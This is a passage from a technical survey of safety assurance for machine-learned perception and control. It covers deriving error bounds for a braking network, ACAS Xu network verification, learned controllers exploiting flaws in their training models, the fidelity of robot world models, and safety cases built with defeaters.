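Training data fill the gap. Each labelled image gives the right answer for one input, and choosing the images and labels implicitly settles questions that a written specification would answer explicitly. Suppose a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall appears 1,700/d pixels high at a distance of d metres, and annotators follow a labelling guide that excludes anyone under 40 pixels. The network then learns to ignore people more than 42.5 metres away. At full braking, the benchmark's car can stop within that distance only from about 26 m/s (93 km/h) or less, so the labelling guide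 effectively sets a speed limit, though nobody reviewed it as a safety requirement.

This unwritten specification is also unreliable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that training sets are so large that another AI system often labels them. Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* that a trained network may give wrong answers even for images it was trained on.

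### What the substitutes prove

Since a full specification is out of reach, teams use requirements that cover part of it:

| Requirement | Example | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Changing every pixel of a test image by up to 1% doesn't change the answer | The answer is stable around the tested images | Whether the answer is right; all other images |
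| Input-output property | If an aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn | The property holds for every input in the stated range | Other inputs; the effect of many outputs in a row |
| Partial specification | The distance estimate stays between 0 and 60 metres | Some absurd outputs can't occur | Wrong outputs that look plausible |
| Human performance | Blur that doesn't affect people's recognition doesn't affect the network's | The network tolerates the tested changes as well as people do | Errors on clear images; conditions in which people also fail |
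| Statistical target | The network detects at least 99% of pedestrians | A miss rate, at a stated confidence, in conditions like those of the test | Which pedestrians it misses, and for how long |
| Dataset requirement | The data include 100 images of each combination of light, weather and distance | The data cover the listed cases | What the network learned from them |

Local robustness is the easiest of these to state formally. For an image x, a network N and a limit ε, it requires N(x′) = N(x) for every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel. This matters because people can make a network misread an image with changes too small to see. But a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust. A pedestrian who takes one step also changes many pixels by far more than 1%, so a proof for ε = 1% doesn't cover ordinary movement. Bloomfield and Rushby object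 that accurate perception is what matters, not robustness. They add that, as of 2024, methods that guarantee robustness had not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car.

Human performance gives teams a meaningful basis for deciding how much change to an image a network must tolerate. A team can blur or darken images step by step until people start to make mistakes, then require the network to stay reliable up to that point. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes earlier work that set reliability requirements for machine vision this way.

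The usual statistical target is recall, the share of real pedestrians that the network detects. If 5% of the test images show night scenes, a network that detects every pedestrian by day but only 80% at night has an overall recall of 99%. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) therefore recommends stating the operating conditions in each performance requirement. The team would then have to report recall at night separately, which would reveal the weakness.

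Requirements on the dataset are easy to check but can call for a very large number of images. Six attributes with five values each have 15,625 combinations, so collecting 100 images of each would take about 1.6 million images. A team has to use the hazards to decide which combinations matter. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this approach as traditional assurance adjusted for machine learning, in which engineers write requirements, identify hazards, and then collect training data good enough to cover both. They consider it good practice but don't think it provides enough assurance for a car's picture of its surroundings.

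Partial specifications can also be built into a system. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a "shield" provably keeps a learning agent within given safety rules, in training and in use. But the shield needs a simplified model of the environment that is both correct and useful, which is still difficult to produce.

### Deriving a component requirement from a system requirement

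The figure for how good the network must be has to come from the system requirement, because none of these substitutes provides it. The car industry expects teams to connect the two, and BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) describes a phase for defining the safety requirements allocated to the AI system.

Suppose the braking controller brakes fully as soon as the network's estimate is 30 metres or less, and then keeps braking. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, the derivation is as follows:

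1. The system requirement is that the car stops before the obstacle.
2. At 7.93 m/s², the car needs 20² / (2 × 7.93) = 25.2 metres to stop.
3. Braking must therefore begin while the true distance is more than 25.2 metres.
4. If the estimate is 30 metres at that moment, it can exceed the true distance by at most 30 − 25.2 = 4.8 metres.
5. A delay of one 0.05-second step uses up another metre, which leaves 3.8 metres.

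(The benchmark's method of updating the distance takes up a further half metre, which the calculation ignores.)

For a trigger distance T, speed v, delay τ and deceleration a, the permitted overestimate is:

e = T − vτ − v²/(2a)

With the trigger at 30 metres and a delay of 0.05 seconds, it depends heavily on speed:

| Speed | Permitted overestimate |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 23.2 m |
| 15 m/s | 15.1 m |
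| 20 m/s | 3.8 m |
| 21 m/s | 1.1 m |
| 22 m/s | None: even an exact estimate comes too late |

A single accuracy figure for all speeds would be far too strict at 10 m/s or too lax at 21 m/s. The result also depends on the environment model. On a wet road, the car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so a 30-metre braking trigger is unsafe even with a perfectly accurate network, and the team has to change the controller.

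A rule against needless braking also limits how far the network can underestimate the distance. If the car must not brake while the obstacle is more than 40 metres away, the network must not report 30 metres or less at those distances. At 20 m/s and near the trigger, the estimate can therefore be about 10 metres too low but only 3.8 metres too high.

A low average error isn't enough to meet these limits. One of the small networks tested on the benchmark has a mean error of 0.38 metres, a tenth of what the car can tolerate at 20 m/s. But the mean would be the same if nine in every ten estimates were exact and the other was off by 3.8 metres.

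*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* calls a derived requirement of this kind a "perception contract". It builds on studies of lane keeping and aircraft landing in which researchers could prove that the contract was enough for safety. As with other bounds on perception, they could only test whether the real network satisfied it. Even so, the derivation replaces an unanswerable question about pixels with one that a distance sensor can help answer.

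### Errors that persist

At 20 m/s the car moves one metre between frames. If the other estimates are exact, it can lose any three frames in a row and still stop in time, however large the errors in those frames. If it loses five frames (a quarter of a second) just as it reaches the trigger distance, it can't stop in time. A single overestimate of 20 metres is therefore harmless, while a constant overestimate of 4 metres can cause a collision. Requiring the estimate in every frame to be within 3.8 metres of the true distance is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary.

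Systems that remember earlier detections can tolerate longer gaps. In the example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker forgets a stopped car only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If a detector misses 10% of frames at random, the chance that any given 14 frames in a row are all misses is one in 100 trillion. Suppose a second detector misses only 0.1% of frames, but these are all the frames of one van in a thousand. The car hits that van, so the second detector is much less safe than the first, even though its recall is 99.9% rather than 90%.

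A requirement should therefore limit how many errors can occur in a row. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023) gives the example of requiring that each pedestrian in the critical range be correctly detected within any sequence of a given length.

A detection requirement may not be enough if "detected" only means that the system noticed something. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that its sensors first registered her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system then repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle, other and unknown, so the tracker never determined where she was going. The car would have scored well on a test that counted any detection as a success. The requirement has to cover what the braking decision uses, which here was her predicted path.

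### The ACAS Xu networks

Requirements are easier to write for a learned controller whose inputs are physical quantities. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Its designers computed a large table of advisories, and researchers then proposed compressing it a thousandfold into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The inputs include the other aircraft's distance, bearing and heading, and both aircraft's speeds. The output is one of five advisories: do nothing, or turn left or right at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

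*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that can prove input-output properties of such networks. One property requires the network to command a turn if the other aircraft, called the intruder, is directly ahead and approaching. The program searches for an input that meets this condition but for which the network doesn't command a turn. If it can show that there is none, the property holds. The neurons are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With 300 of them, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of these two cases. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by solving the linear equations first and temporarily letting neurons' outputs break the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations, and splits a neuron into two cases only when it has to.

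A proof of this kind is open-loop: it covers a single run of the network. It assumes a range for each input and nothing about how aircraft fly, so an error in a flight model can't invalidate it. But it doesn't establish that the aircraft avoids a collision. A network that alternated between left and right turn commands every second would satisfy the property, yet the aircraft would follow a nearly straight path into the intruder.

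Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They assumed that:

- the intruder flies straight at constant speed
- the aircraft under control also keeps a constant speed, and receives a new advisory every second
- its turn rates are exactly those of the advisories
- its sensors are perfect
- it follows each advisory exactly and immediately

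Real flights are harder than these assumptions allow for, so a proof that relies on them would be weak evidence of safety. But if a collision happens even under these assumptions, that is strong evidence of a fault, because noise or a slow pilot can't have caused it.

They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. They then started from every possible near collision, defined as less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time. If a chain of states led back to an encounter that began outside the system's range of about 18.5 km, the rounded system was unsafe. The method only requires running the networks, so it works for networks of any size or design.

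It usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one case, a slow aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it, and the system turned the slow aircraft back into that path.

In another case, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180° to 180°. These values represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure. A local robustness check would probably have missed it, because such a check compares inputs that are numerically close.

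Random testing finds few of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million and found about 17 unsafe encounters per batch when the aircraft were at equal altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the simulations produced about one unsafe encounter every 14 batches.

The safety proof for the rounded system covers speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft under control, and any intruder speed within the system's limits. The controlled aircraft's speeds are around the speed of sound, so the proof covers few real flights. It also applies only if the aircraft uses the rounding. With the original networks, the analysis found a failure at 964 feet per second. These results are for an early prototype. The analysis covered only the networks, so it remains open whether the original table has the same faults.

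Researchers have since extended both kinds of analysis. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the open-loop method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) concludes that the field has to go beyond classical network verification, because a learned controller's correctness depends on how it interacts with its environment over time. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) addresses how to repair a controller that fails closed-loop verification. Most existing repair methods retrain the network a little, so they can't guarantee that the repair will ever succeed or even make progress.

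### Replacing conventional controllers with learned ones

Teams that replace a conventional controller usually already have requirements for it and would like to reuse them. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested how well this works for a fuel controller, a wind turbine and a steam condenser, each with a conventional and a learned version, using eight requirements in signal temporal logic. They used a falsifier, a program that searches for inputs that make the system break a requirement. According to the paper's text, it found such inputs for seven requirements with the conventional controllers and five with the learned ones, but a table in the paper gives eight and six. For the condenser, the search took 0.2 seconds on average with the conventional controller and 73.9 seconds with the learned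 ones.

Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that learned controllers make falsification less effective, but the learned controllers may instead break the requirements less often. The condenser's pressure has to stay within a narrow band for five seconds, and the conventional version failed almost at once in all 30 searches. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to plant the same faults in both versions and count how many the falsifier finds in each. The falsifier could still check all eight requirements on every run, but a search that finds no violation is hard to interpret.

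Reviewers have often checked limits on signals by reading the design, where a conventional controller may have a block that cuts off any command above a maximum. In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) looked for such blocks in 62 controllers and found them in 10 of the 31 conventional ones and 4 of the 31 learned ones. They attribute the difference to developers who teach the limit through penalties in training, which leave no visible trace in the finished design. The 13 practitioners they surveyed rated such blocks as more essential in learned controllers than in conventional ones, so a reviewer may believe that a limit is there when it isn't.

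The comparison between learned and conventional controllers is weaker than it looks, because it mostly reflects one popular template. Of the 31 learned controllers, 23 use the same standard wrapper, which contains no limiter. Four of the other eight have one, a higher share than among the conventional controllers. A simple remedy is to put a limiter after the network. Engineers can then prove, without analysing the network, that the command never exceeds the maximum.

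### Complete specifications or guards

The limiter is a very small example of a guard, a conventional component that checks or overrides a learned one. Whether guards can replace a specification of the learned component is disputed.

Rueß and Burton observe that certification already requires correct and complete specifications before operation. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* adds that engineers need specifications to test components separately and to build large systems from parts. For example, if the braking network has a bound of 3.8 metres, the team can retrain it and check only that it still meets the bound. Without a bound, the team has to repeat the closed-loop analysis.

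A complete specification may be achievable for controllers. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* describes safety requirements as often straightforward to state. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) checks a small learned car controller against a full specification for traffic of two to five cars. The researchers had trained the controller with frequent emergency stops by other cars to teach it to handle them, but the check, which took 1.9 hours, still found 11,059 regions of inputs with violations. This doesn't show how often the car would crash, since the regions may be tiny or rare. But without the specification, the team could have mistaken good training results for safety.

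Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust the learned component as little as possible, because they consider it infeasible to understand one well enough for traditional assurance. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace. Conventional navigation can detect when it is leaving and conventional guidance can bring it back, so nobody has to specify what the neural networks do.

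This works because the guard can detect the danger without machine learning. A guard for a self-driving car has to locate other road users, which usually takes learned perception, and in that case the missing specification is a problem for the guard too. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem. Simple collision detection with emergency braking might avoid it, but they note that forward collisions are only one kind of accident and that such guards intervene abruptly.

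For the benchmark's single hazard, a stopped vehicle ahead, a radar guard might be enough. If the radar is accurate to half a metre and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the guard has to brake when the radar reads 26.7 metres, which allows 25.2 metres for stopping, 1 for the delay and 0.5 for the radar's error. As long as it does, the car stops in time however wrong the camera network is. But manhole covers can produce radar echoes too, as Rueß and Burton mention, and a car that brakes fully for each of them endangers the traffic behind. If engineers filter out doubtful echoes, they have to show that the filter never removes the echo of a stopped car.

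That is again a requirement to detect every obstacle, but engineers can calculate how strongly a car reflects radar, and they can't calculate which objects a camera network will recognise. For hazards that no conventional sensor can detect reliably, such as a pedestrian about to step out from behind a van, a guard would also need learned perception. In those cases, the derived error bound is the best requirement available, and most of the evidence that the network meets it comes from tests.

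## Judging a model that the controller was trained in

Engineers often train a controller in a model so that its mistakes while learning, such as crashing a car, do no harm. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out commands, receives rewards for the results, and adjusts the controller to increase those rewards. The controller adapts to everything in the model, including the model's errors, so the training model affects safety even if it isn't part of the safety argument.

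### How training finds the model's errors

A controller's score in a model, Jₘ, is its real performance J plus an error e, which depends on the controller π:

Jₘ(π) = J(π) + e(π)

Training only has access to Jₘ, and proceeds roughly like this:

1. The program runs the current controller in the model and adds up the rewards.
2. It changes the controller slightly and keeps the changes that raise Jₘ.
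3. Some changes raise J, because the controller drives better. Others raise e, because they lead to states where the model is too lenient. The program can't tell these apart.
4. After thousands of rounds, the controller favours states where the model is too lenient and avoids those where it is too harsh.

A team that picks the controller with the highest estimated success rate can overestimate that rate even if the model is right on average. Suppose 100 controllers would each stop in time in 90% of real runs, and the model's estimates of that rate have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 95%, which is about 5 points too high.

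The car in the braking benchmark slows at 2.53 m/s² without braking, an error that training could exploit. Suppose a team trains a new controller and rewards the gentlest braking that still stops the car in time. The best controller in the model calculates the deceleration it needs, v²/(2d), and brakes only for the part that coasting doesn't supply. At 15 m/s and 50 metres from the obstacle, it doesn't brake at all, because the modelled car would coast to a stop in 44.5 metres.

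Suppose the real car has equally strong brakes but, when coasting, slows at a tenth of the modelled rate. It is always closer to the obstacle and moving faster than the model predicts. The controller brakes harder in response, but it reaches full braking only about 4 metres from the obstacle, at 8 m/s, and the car hits the obstacle at roughly 16 km/h. Full braking from the start would have stopped the car in 20 metres.

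A model can get a good fidelity score on other drivers' data and still be wrong in states that the controller often visits. People usually brake for a stopped vehicle, so recordings of them contain little coasting towards one. If the modelled deceleration is off by 2.3 m/s² when the car coasts and by 0.1 m/s² otherwise, the average error is 0.12 m/s² on recordings where the car coasts in 1% of the states. The average error is 1.2 m/s² for a controller that coasts in half the states it visits. A fidelity score is therefore incomplete without the name of the controller that produced the data.

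### From a video game to current robot models

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber documented an early case in their 2018 paper *World Models*. They trained a neural network to model a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the player has to survive, then trained a controller entirely inside that model. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, and could make a fireball fade as it formed. With the model's randomness set low, the controller survived about 2,100 time steps in the model but fewer than 200 in the actual game, no better than moving at random. More randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit and raised survival in the actual game to about 1,100 steps, but too much lowered it again.

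Current learned world models for robots make errors that training could exploit in the same way. In tests reported in *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model showed robots completing tasks after grasps that had failed in the reference simulator. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were for the real robot. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), scores were slightly higher in the model than in reality, even though the starting positions came from the model's own training distribution. If a model counts a failed grasp as a success, training in it gives the controller no signal to improve the grasp. These comparisons used existing policies (learned controllers), so they show that exploitable errors exist, but not how far training inside the models would exploit them.

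Adding failures to a world model's training data can reduce its optimism. However, *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) warns that a drop in optimism can overstate how much the model has improved, because the retrained model also rated successful actions lower. An assessor should ask for the error on real successes and real failures separately.

### Why a shared model hides the error

If a team verifies the gentle braking controller with the equations it was trained in, the proof succeeds because the modelled car always stops in time. Whenever a model is wrong, the controller may depend on the part that is wrong. Training the controller in the same model makes this more likely, because the training rewards such dependence.

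Building the verification model separately can reveal the problem. Suppose other engineers measure how quickly the real car slows when coasting, and use a range of 0.2 to 0.6 m/s² in their model. The verifier then returns a run in which the car rolls towards the obstacle with too little braking.

Two models can have different authors and still share an error. If both teams took the deceleration from the same test log, and the test driver had a foot resting on the brake, both models will contain the same wrong value. Similarly, two image generators trained on frames from the same driving simulator are not independent evidence about a real camera. For every constant that matters to the claim, the assessor should trace the value in each model back to the measurement it came from.

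Using different methods also helps. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot that may hand table legs to a person only if the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are right. The researchers checked the handover with several techniques, including formal verification and simulation-based testing. If the methods disagree about a situation, it can be tried on the real robot. Agreement is weaker evidence, particularly if the methods share assumptions about people.

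### Repairing a controller against counterexamples

When verification fails, a team can change the controller until the verifier finds no more counterexamples. The verifier can find only failures that occur in the model, so it misses those that occur only on the road, and it also passes changes that work only because of a modelling error. These repairs therefore optimise the controller a second time, now against the verification model. Even a separately built model loses some of its independence once its counterexamples have shaped the controller, so the team should reserve some real runs, or a third model, for a final check.

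*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* presents a repair method called ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and give one command per cell:

1. It computes the reachable states step by step until some of them lead to an unsafe state or to one already known to be hopeless.
2. It looks for other commands that keep every modelled continuation safe. If it finds none, it goes back one step and tries again from there.
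3. It combines the changes into one controller, preferring small changes, and leaves all other cells exactly as they were.
4. It resumes verification from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The method's guarantee depends on the computed sets over-approximating the true system's behaviour, which the paper assumes. In its three case studies, the sets account for movement between control steps, but physical constants such as a spacecraft's mass have single values. The method uses the same equations for training, repair and proof, so an error in them would go unnoticed at all three stages.

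The equations in the cruise-control study allow the gap between two cars to change with an acceleration of up to 100 m/s², about ten times gravity. When the cars are closing at 20 m/s, the modelled car can avoid a collision from 2 metres away, while a car that brakes at 7.93 m/s² needs 25 metres. Before repair, the five trained controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of sampled runs. After repair, there were no crashes, and a proof established that the modelled car was safe for unlimited time. But most of the changes apply close to the point where the modelled car can no longer avoid a collision, and a real car would be unable to avoid one long before that point. The unrealistic acceleration does little harm in a comparison of repair methods, but it means the proof isn't useful evidence that a road car would be safe.

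In another case study, a car steers around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells, some in regions that the sampled runs almost never entered. According to the paper, these changes may address rare failures or may only compensate for the verifier's over-approximation. Either way, a team is unlikely to have real measurements from regions its car rarely enters, so the repair puts new commands where the model's accuracy is least certain.

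Local repair still has an advantage over retraining. In the cruise-control study, ReachECO changed the command in about 8% of states when it had the exact boundary of the hopeless region, while a retraining method given the same information changed it in 97%. A team that uses local repair therefore knows which commands to retest, although it also has to test the states that the new commands lead to. The team can add a margin by replacing the single braking figure with a measured range before the repair.

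### Measuring the model with the final controller

To measure the model's fidelity in the states the final controller reaches, the team freezes the controller and repeats the conformance tests with it controlling the brakes, starting at low speed. If the model's error is much larger than on the original held-out data, the controller has probably moved to states the model describes badly, and the team shouldn't rely on the controller's score in the model.

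A surrogate's accuracy can also depend on how the controller ran during recording. Akinwande and colleagues collected the images for their surrogate while the braking controller used the true distance, but in the system they verified, the controller uses a network's estimate. If the network overestimates the distance, the car brakes later and gets closer at higher speed, so it may reach states with few recorded images. Recording again with the controller using the network's estimates would show how accurate the surrogate is in those states.

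The team should also search again for conditions in which the controller succeeds in the model but fails in reality. It can use the verification model to choose candidates. If the car stops in one model but crashes in the other from the same starting state, that state is worth testing in reality.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied a systematic search of this kind to robot policies. They changed one thing at a time, such as an object's position, orientation or size, and ran the policy ten times in a reference simulator under each condition. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then estimated the rates again from new runs. The second estimate matters because some differences look large only by chance.

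They then ran the same policies in seven learned world models. In one task, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four of the models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across all the pairs and models, 95.2% of the predicted changes were too small.

That percentage exaggerates the models' optimism, because the researchers chose the pairs for their large drops in the reference simulator, and no model can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. To find errors in the other direction, they would also have had to look for sharp drops in the world models and check them in the simulator. But for a safety claim, the drops that a model misses matter most.

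The team has to repeat all these checks after every retraining or repair, because a new controller may exploit different errors. The team can use the latest real runs to correct the model and then train again, but those runs no longer count as a test of the corrected model, so it needs new real runs with the final controller.

### Do learned world models predict real success and failure?

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) tests whether a world model's uncertainty can serve as an alarm during operation. Ward, Ho and colleagues trained the model only on successful runs of a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables under remote human control. On 7 normal runs and 9 failures, the alarm was right 92% of the time on average. Even if it had caught all nine failures, its true miss rate could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Akinwande and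 colleagues cite the paper for the claim that failures found in world models transfer to real systems, but it did not test that claim.

Such an alarm could help a team notice when a controller leaves the states the model has learned. Ward and colleagues also suggest a future system that corrects the robot by choosing the actions that minimise the model's uncertainty. This would make the alarm another target for optimisation. The robot would move towards states where the model's uncertainty is low, which may include some where its predictions are wrong.

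Other researchers do compare success rates in a world model with those in a reference environment. They usually calculate the Pearson correlation between the two, which is 1 if the rates plotted against each other lie on a rising straight line and around 0 if they have no linear relationship. *ProWorld* (2026), *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *Physical Canvas* (2026) use real robots as the reference, while DreamTrue and the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues use a simulator.

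| Study | Design | Reference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 sessions each; the model receives each policy's actions | Real robots | 0.98 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 policy–task pairs, closed loop | Real robots | 0.95 |
| *Physical Canvas* | 3 policies, 4 tasks, 60 scenes for each combination | Real robots | 0.89, averaged over tasks |
| *DreamTrue* | 4 policies, 3 tasks at 2 difficulties, 240 action sequences | Simulator | 0.94, for rank order |
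| Zhang and colleagues | 5 policies, 20 tasks, 50 runs for each combination, closed loop | Simulator | −0.31 to 0.60 for seven models, averaged over tasks |

Part of the spread comes from differences between the tests. Testing a model on actions supplied in advance is easier than testing it in a closed loop, where an early error in the images affects everything the policy does next. Combining tasks can also raise the correlation, because a model that predicts which tasks are hard can score well even if it can't predict which policy is better at any of them. Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task. When they ran the simulator a second time, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.94, so random variation doesn't explain the models' low scores.

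The high correlations also come from the models' own developers. Ctrl-World, which appears in two of the studies, scored 0.33 in the ProWorld comparison and 0.17 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Poor adaptation to a new robot may partly explain these low scores, but a team that uses somebody else's world model has the same problem.

A model can also predict how often policies succeed without predicting where they fail. The best of the seven models had a correlation of 0.60 for success but only 0.05 for the stage at which policies failed. Zhang and colleagues also collected 400 runs on a real humanoid robot. The model that best predicted where different policies failed at sweeping rubbish had a correlation of 0.47 for that task but only 0.05 for collecting clothes. An assessor should therefore ask for results on the task in question. All these studies concern robots that handle objects,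 so they are weak evidence about models of traffic.

### Ranking policies and estimating rare failures

A model can rank policies perfectly and still get every failure rate wrong. If it adds 10 points to each policy's success rate, the correlation remains 1. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, therefore defines a separate measure, the mean bias error:

MBE = (1/N) Σ (Sᵢ − Rᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the success rate in the model, Rᵢ is the real one, and N is the number of comparisons. A bias near zero isn't enough either, because errors in opposite directions cancel. DreamTrue's improved model had a bias of only 0.42 points, but its estimates were off by 7.08 points on average.

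A good ranking is enough for choosing which policies to develop further, but a safety claim needs the failure rate itself. ProWorld's results follow the line y = 0.82x + 10.53, where x is the real success rate and y the modelled one, both in per cent. A policy that always fails would score about 11%. If the line holds for success rates near 100%, a policy that fails once in 100 runs would score 91.7% and one that fails once in 1,000 would score 92.4%. Both would appear to fail about 8% of the time, which is far too often and almost hides the tenfold difference between their real failure rates.

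Correcting the scores with the fitted line wouldn't solve this, because nobody has enough real failures to fit the line for very reliable policies. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 95% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure. Errors in judging the videos are also too common. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models label the outcomes and an expert settle their disagreements. When human judges checked a sample of the labels on which the AI models agreed, they concurred with 97%. If even a fraction of the other 3% are successes mislabelled as failures, they would outnumber the real failures of a very reliable policy.

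The zero-failure rule requires about 300,000 real runs to confirm a modelled failure rate of one in 100,000, and a team that had done that many would have little need for the model. Learned world models are more useful for suggesting failures, which the team can then try to reproduce on the real system one at a time. This works only if there are few enough false alarms to check. In one task, a model in the study by Zhang and colleagues predicted that nearly every run would fail at the first grasp, but the true figure was between 18% and 36%.

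## Putting the evidence into a safety case and keeping it valid in operation

A verifier's proof applies to a model of a car, but the people who approve a braking system have to decide whether it is acceptably safe in real cars. A safety case sets out in writing the steps from the proof to that decision. It breaks the claim that the system is acceptably safe into smaller claims, until evidence can support each one directly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case's claims as statements that can be true or false, its evidence as artefacts that establish facts, and its arguments as the reasoning that links the evidence to the claims.

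### Where the proof goes

The top claim for the braking system might be that, within its operational design domain (ODD), the car stops short of a stationary vehicle. It needs at least five supporting claims:

1. The modelled car meets the specification from every listed starting state.
2. The environment model is adequate for this use.
3. The specification is adequate: a car that obeys it avoids the hazards and behaves as people want.
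4. The car on the road runs the same networks, software and control frequency that the verifier analysed.
5. The conditions that the proof assumes hold in operation, or the system detects when they don't and responds safely.

The proof is evidence for claim 1 only. Claims 2 and 3 need their own evidence, such as brake tests and hazard analysis. They deserve most of an assessor's time, because Bloomfield and Rushby trace aviation's failures to problems with requirements rather than verification.

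Teams often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a separate symbol for assumptions. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard example of the notation in which "All hazards have been identified" is an assumption, although this is one of the hardest things to establish about any system. A team could make "the environment model is accurate" an assumption too, and the diagram would look complete without any evidence for claim 2. An assessor should read the assumptions first and ask which of them ought to be claims supported by evidence.

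Yan and colleagues also automate part of the work. Engineers write each requirement in restricted English, and a program turns it into a formula, sends it to a suitable verifier and puts the result into the safety case. When the robot's software changes, the program can repeat the proofs without human help, although people still have to restate any requirement that changes. This prevents a team from relying on proofs about an earlier version of the software. But the proofs are about a model of the software, so repeating them adds no evidence that the team's model of the robot's surroundings is correct or up to date.

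### Recording doubts as defeaters

People who build a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby helped develop, counters this by having them record doubts in the case itself. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe the process:

1. Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the case, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here".
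2. The team either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a defeater, a specific counter-claim, and investigates it.
3. If the evidence supports the defeater, the team has confirmed it and has to change the case, and possibly the system. If the flaw is insignificant, the team may instead accept it explicitly as a residual risk.
4. If the evidence shows that the defeater is false, the team has refuted it. The record stays in the case for later readers who have the same doubt.

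Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, records objections of this kind as counter-arguments. For the braking system, the record might look like this (the investigations are invented):

| Claim | Defeater | Investigation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proof | Rounding errors in the verifier hide an unsafe state | None yet | Open |
| 2. Environment model | A real car coasts much further than the modelled one | Coasting tests on a level road | Confirmed: the team corrects the model and repeats the proof |
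| 2. Environment model | The image generator can't produce rain | Review of its inputs | Confirmed: the team excludes rain from the ODD |
| 3. Specification | The car may roll forward after it stops | The rule G (d > 0) still applies after the stop | Refuted |
| 3. Specification | A car that brakes on an empty road passes | A controller that always brakes passes | Confirmed: the team adds a rule and runs without an obstacle |
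| 4. Same system | A workshop could install a different version of the network | The car compares checksums when it starts | Refuted |

In the Assurance 2.0 tool, a claim counts as true only if everything below it does, so the single open doubt about rounding leaves the top claim unsupported.

A defeater can have defeaters of its own. An engineer might object that the modelled brakes are too strong and cite four long stops on a wet road. A colleague might reply that the test car had worn tyres, which the ODD excludes. If the reply is correct, it refutes the objection. But the case now depends on owners replacing their tyres in time, so somebody should raise that as a new defeater.

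The tool treats each argument and piece of evidence as sound until someone attaches a defeater, so a case without defeaters may have no flaws or may never have been examined. Refuted defeaters show how hard the team has looked for flaws, but counting them is less useful. Herd and Burton describe an earlier method that measures confidence as the share of defeaters eliminated, and point out that eliminating three out of five doesn't mean 60% confidence. A team could also raise its score by adding doubts that are easy to refute.

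### How weak evidence lowers a test result

Some doubts don't have a yes-or-no answer. A network may pass 99.5% of its tests even though a few of the labels are wrong and the test data may not resemble the road. Subjective logic is a way to calculate how far such problems should reduce confidence in the result. It describes an opinion about a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r successes and s failures, they are:

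b = r / (r + s + 2)

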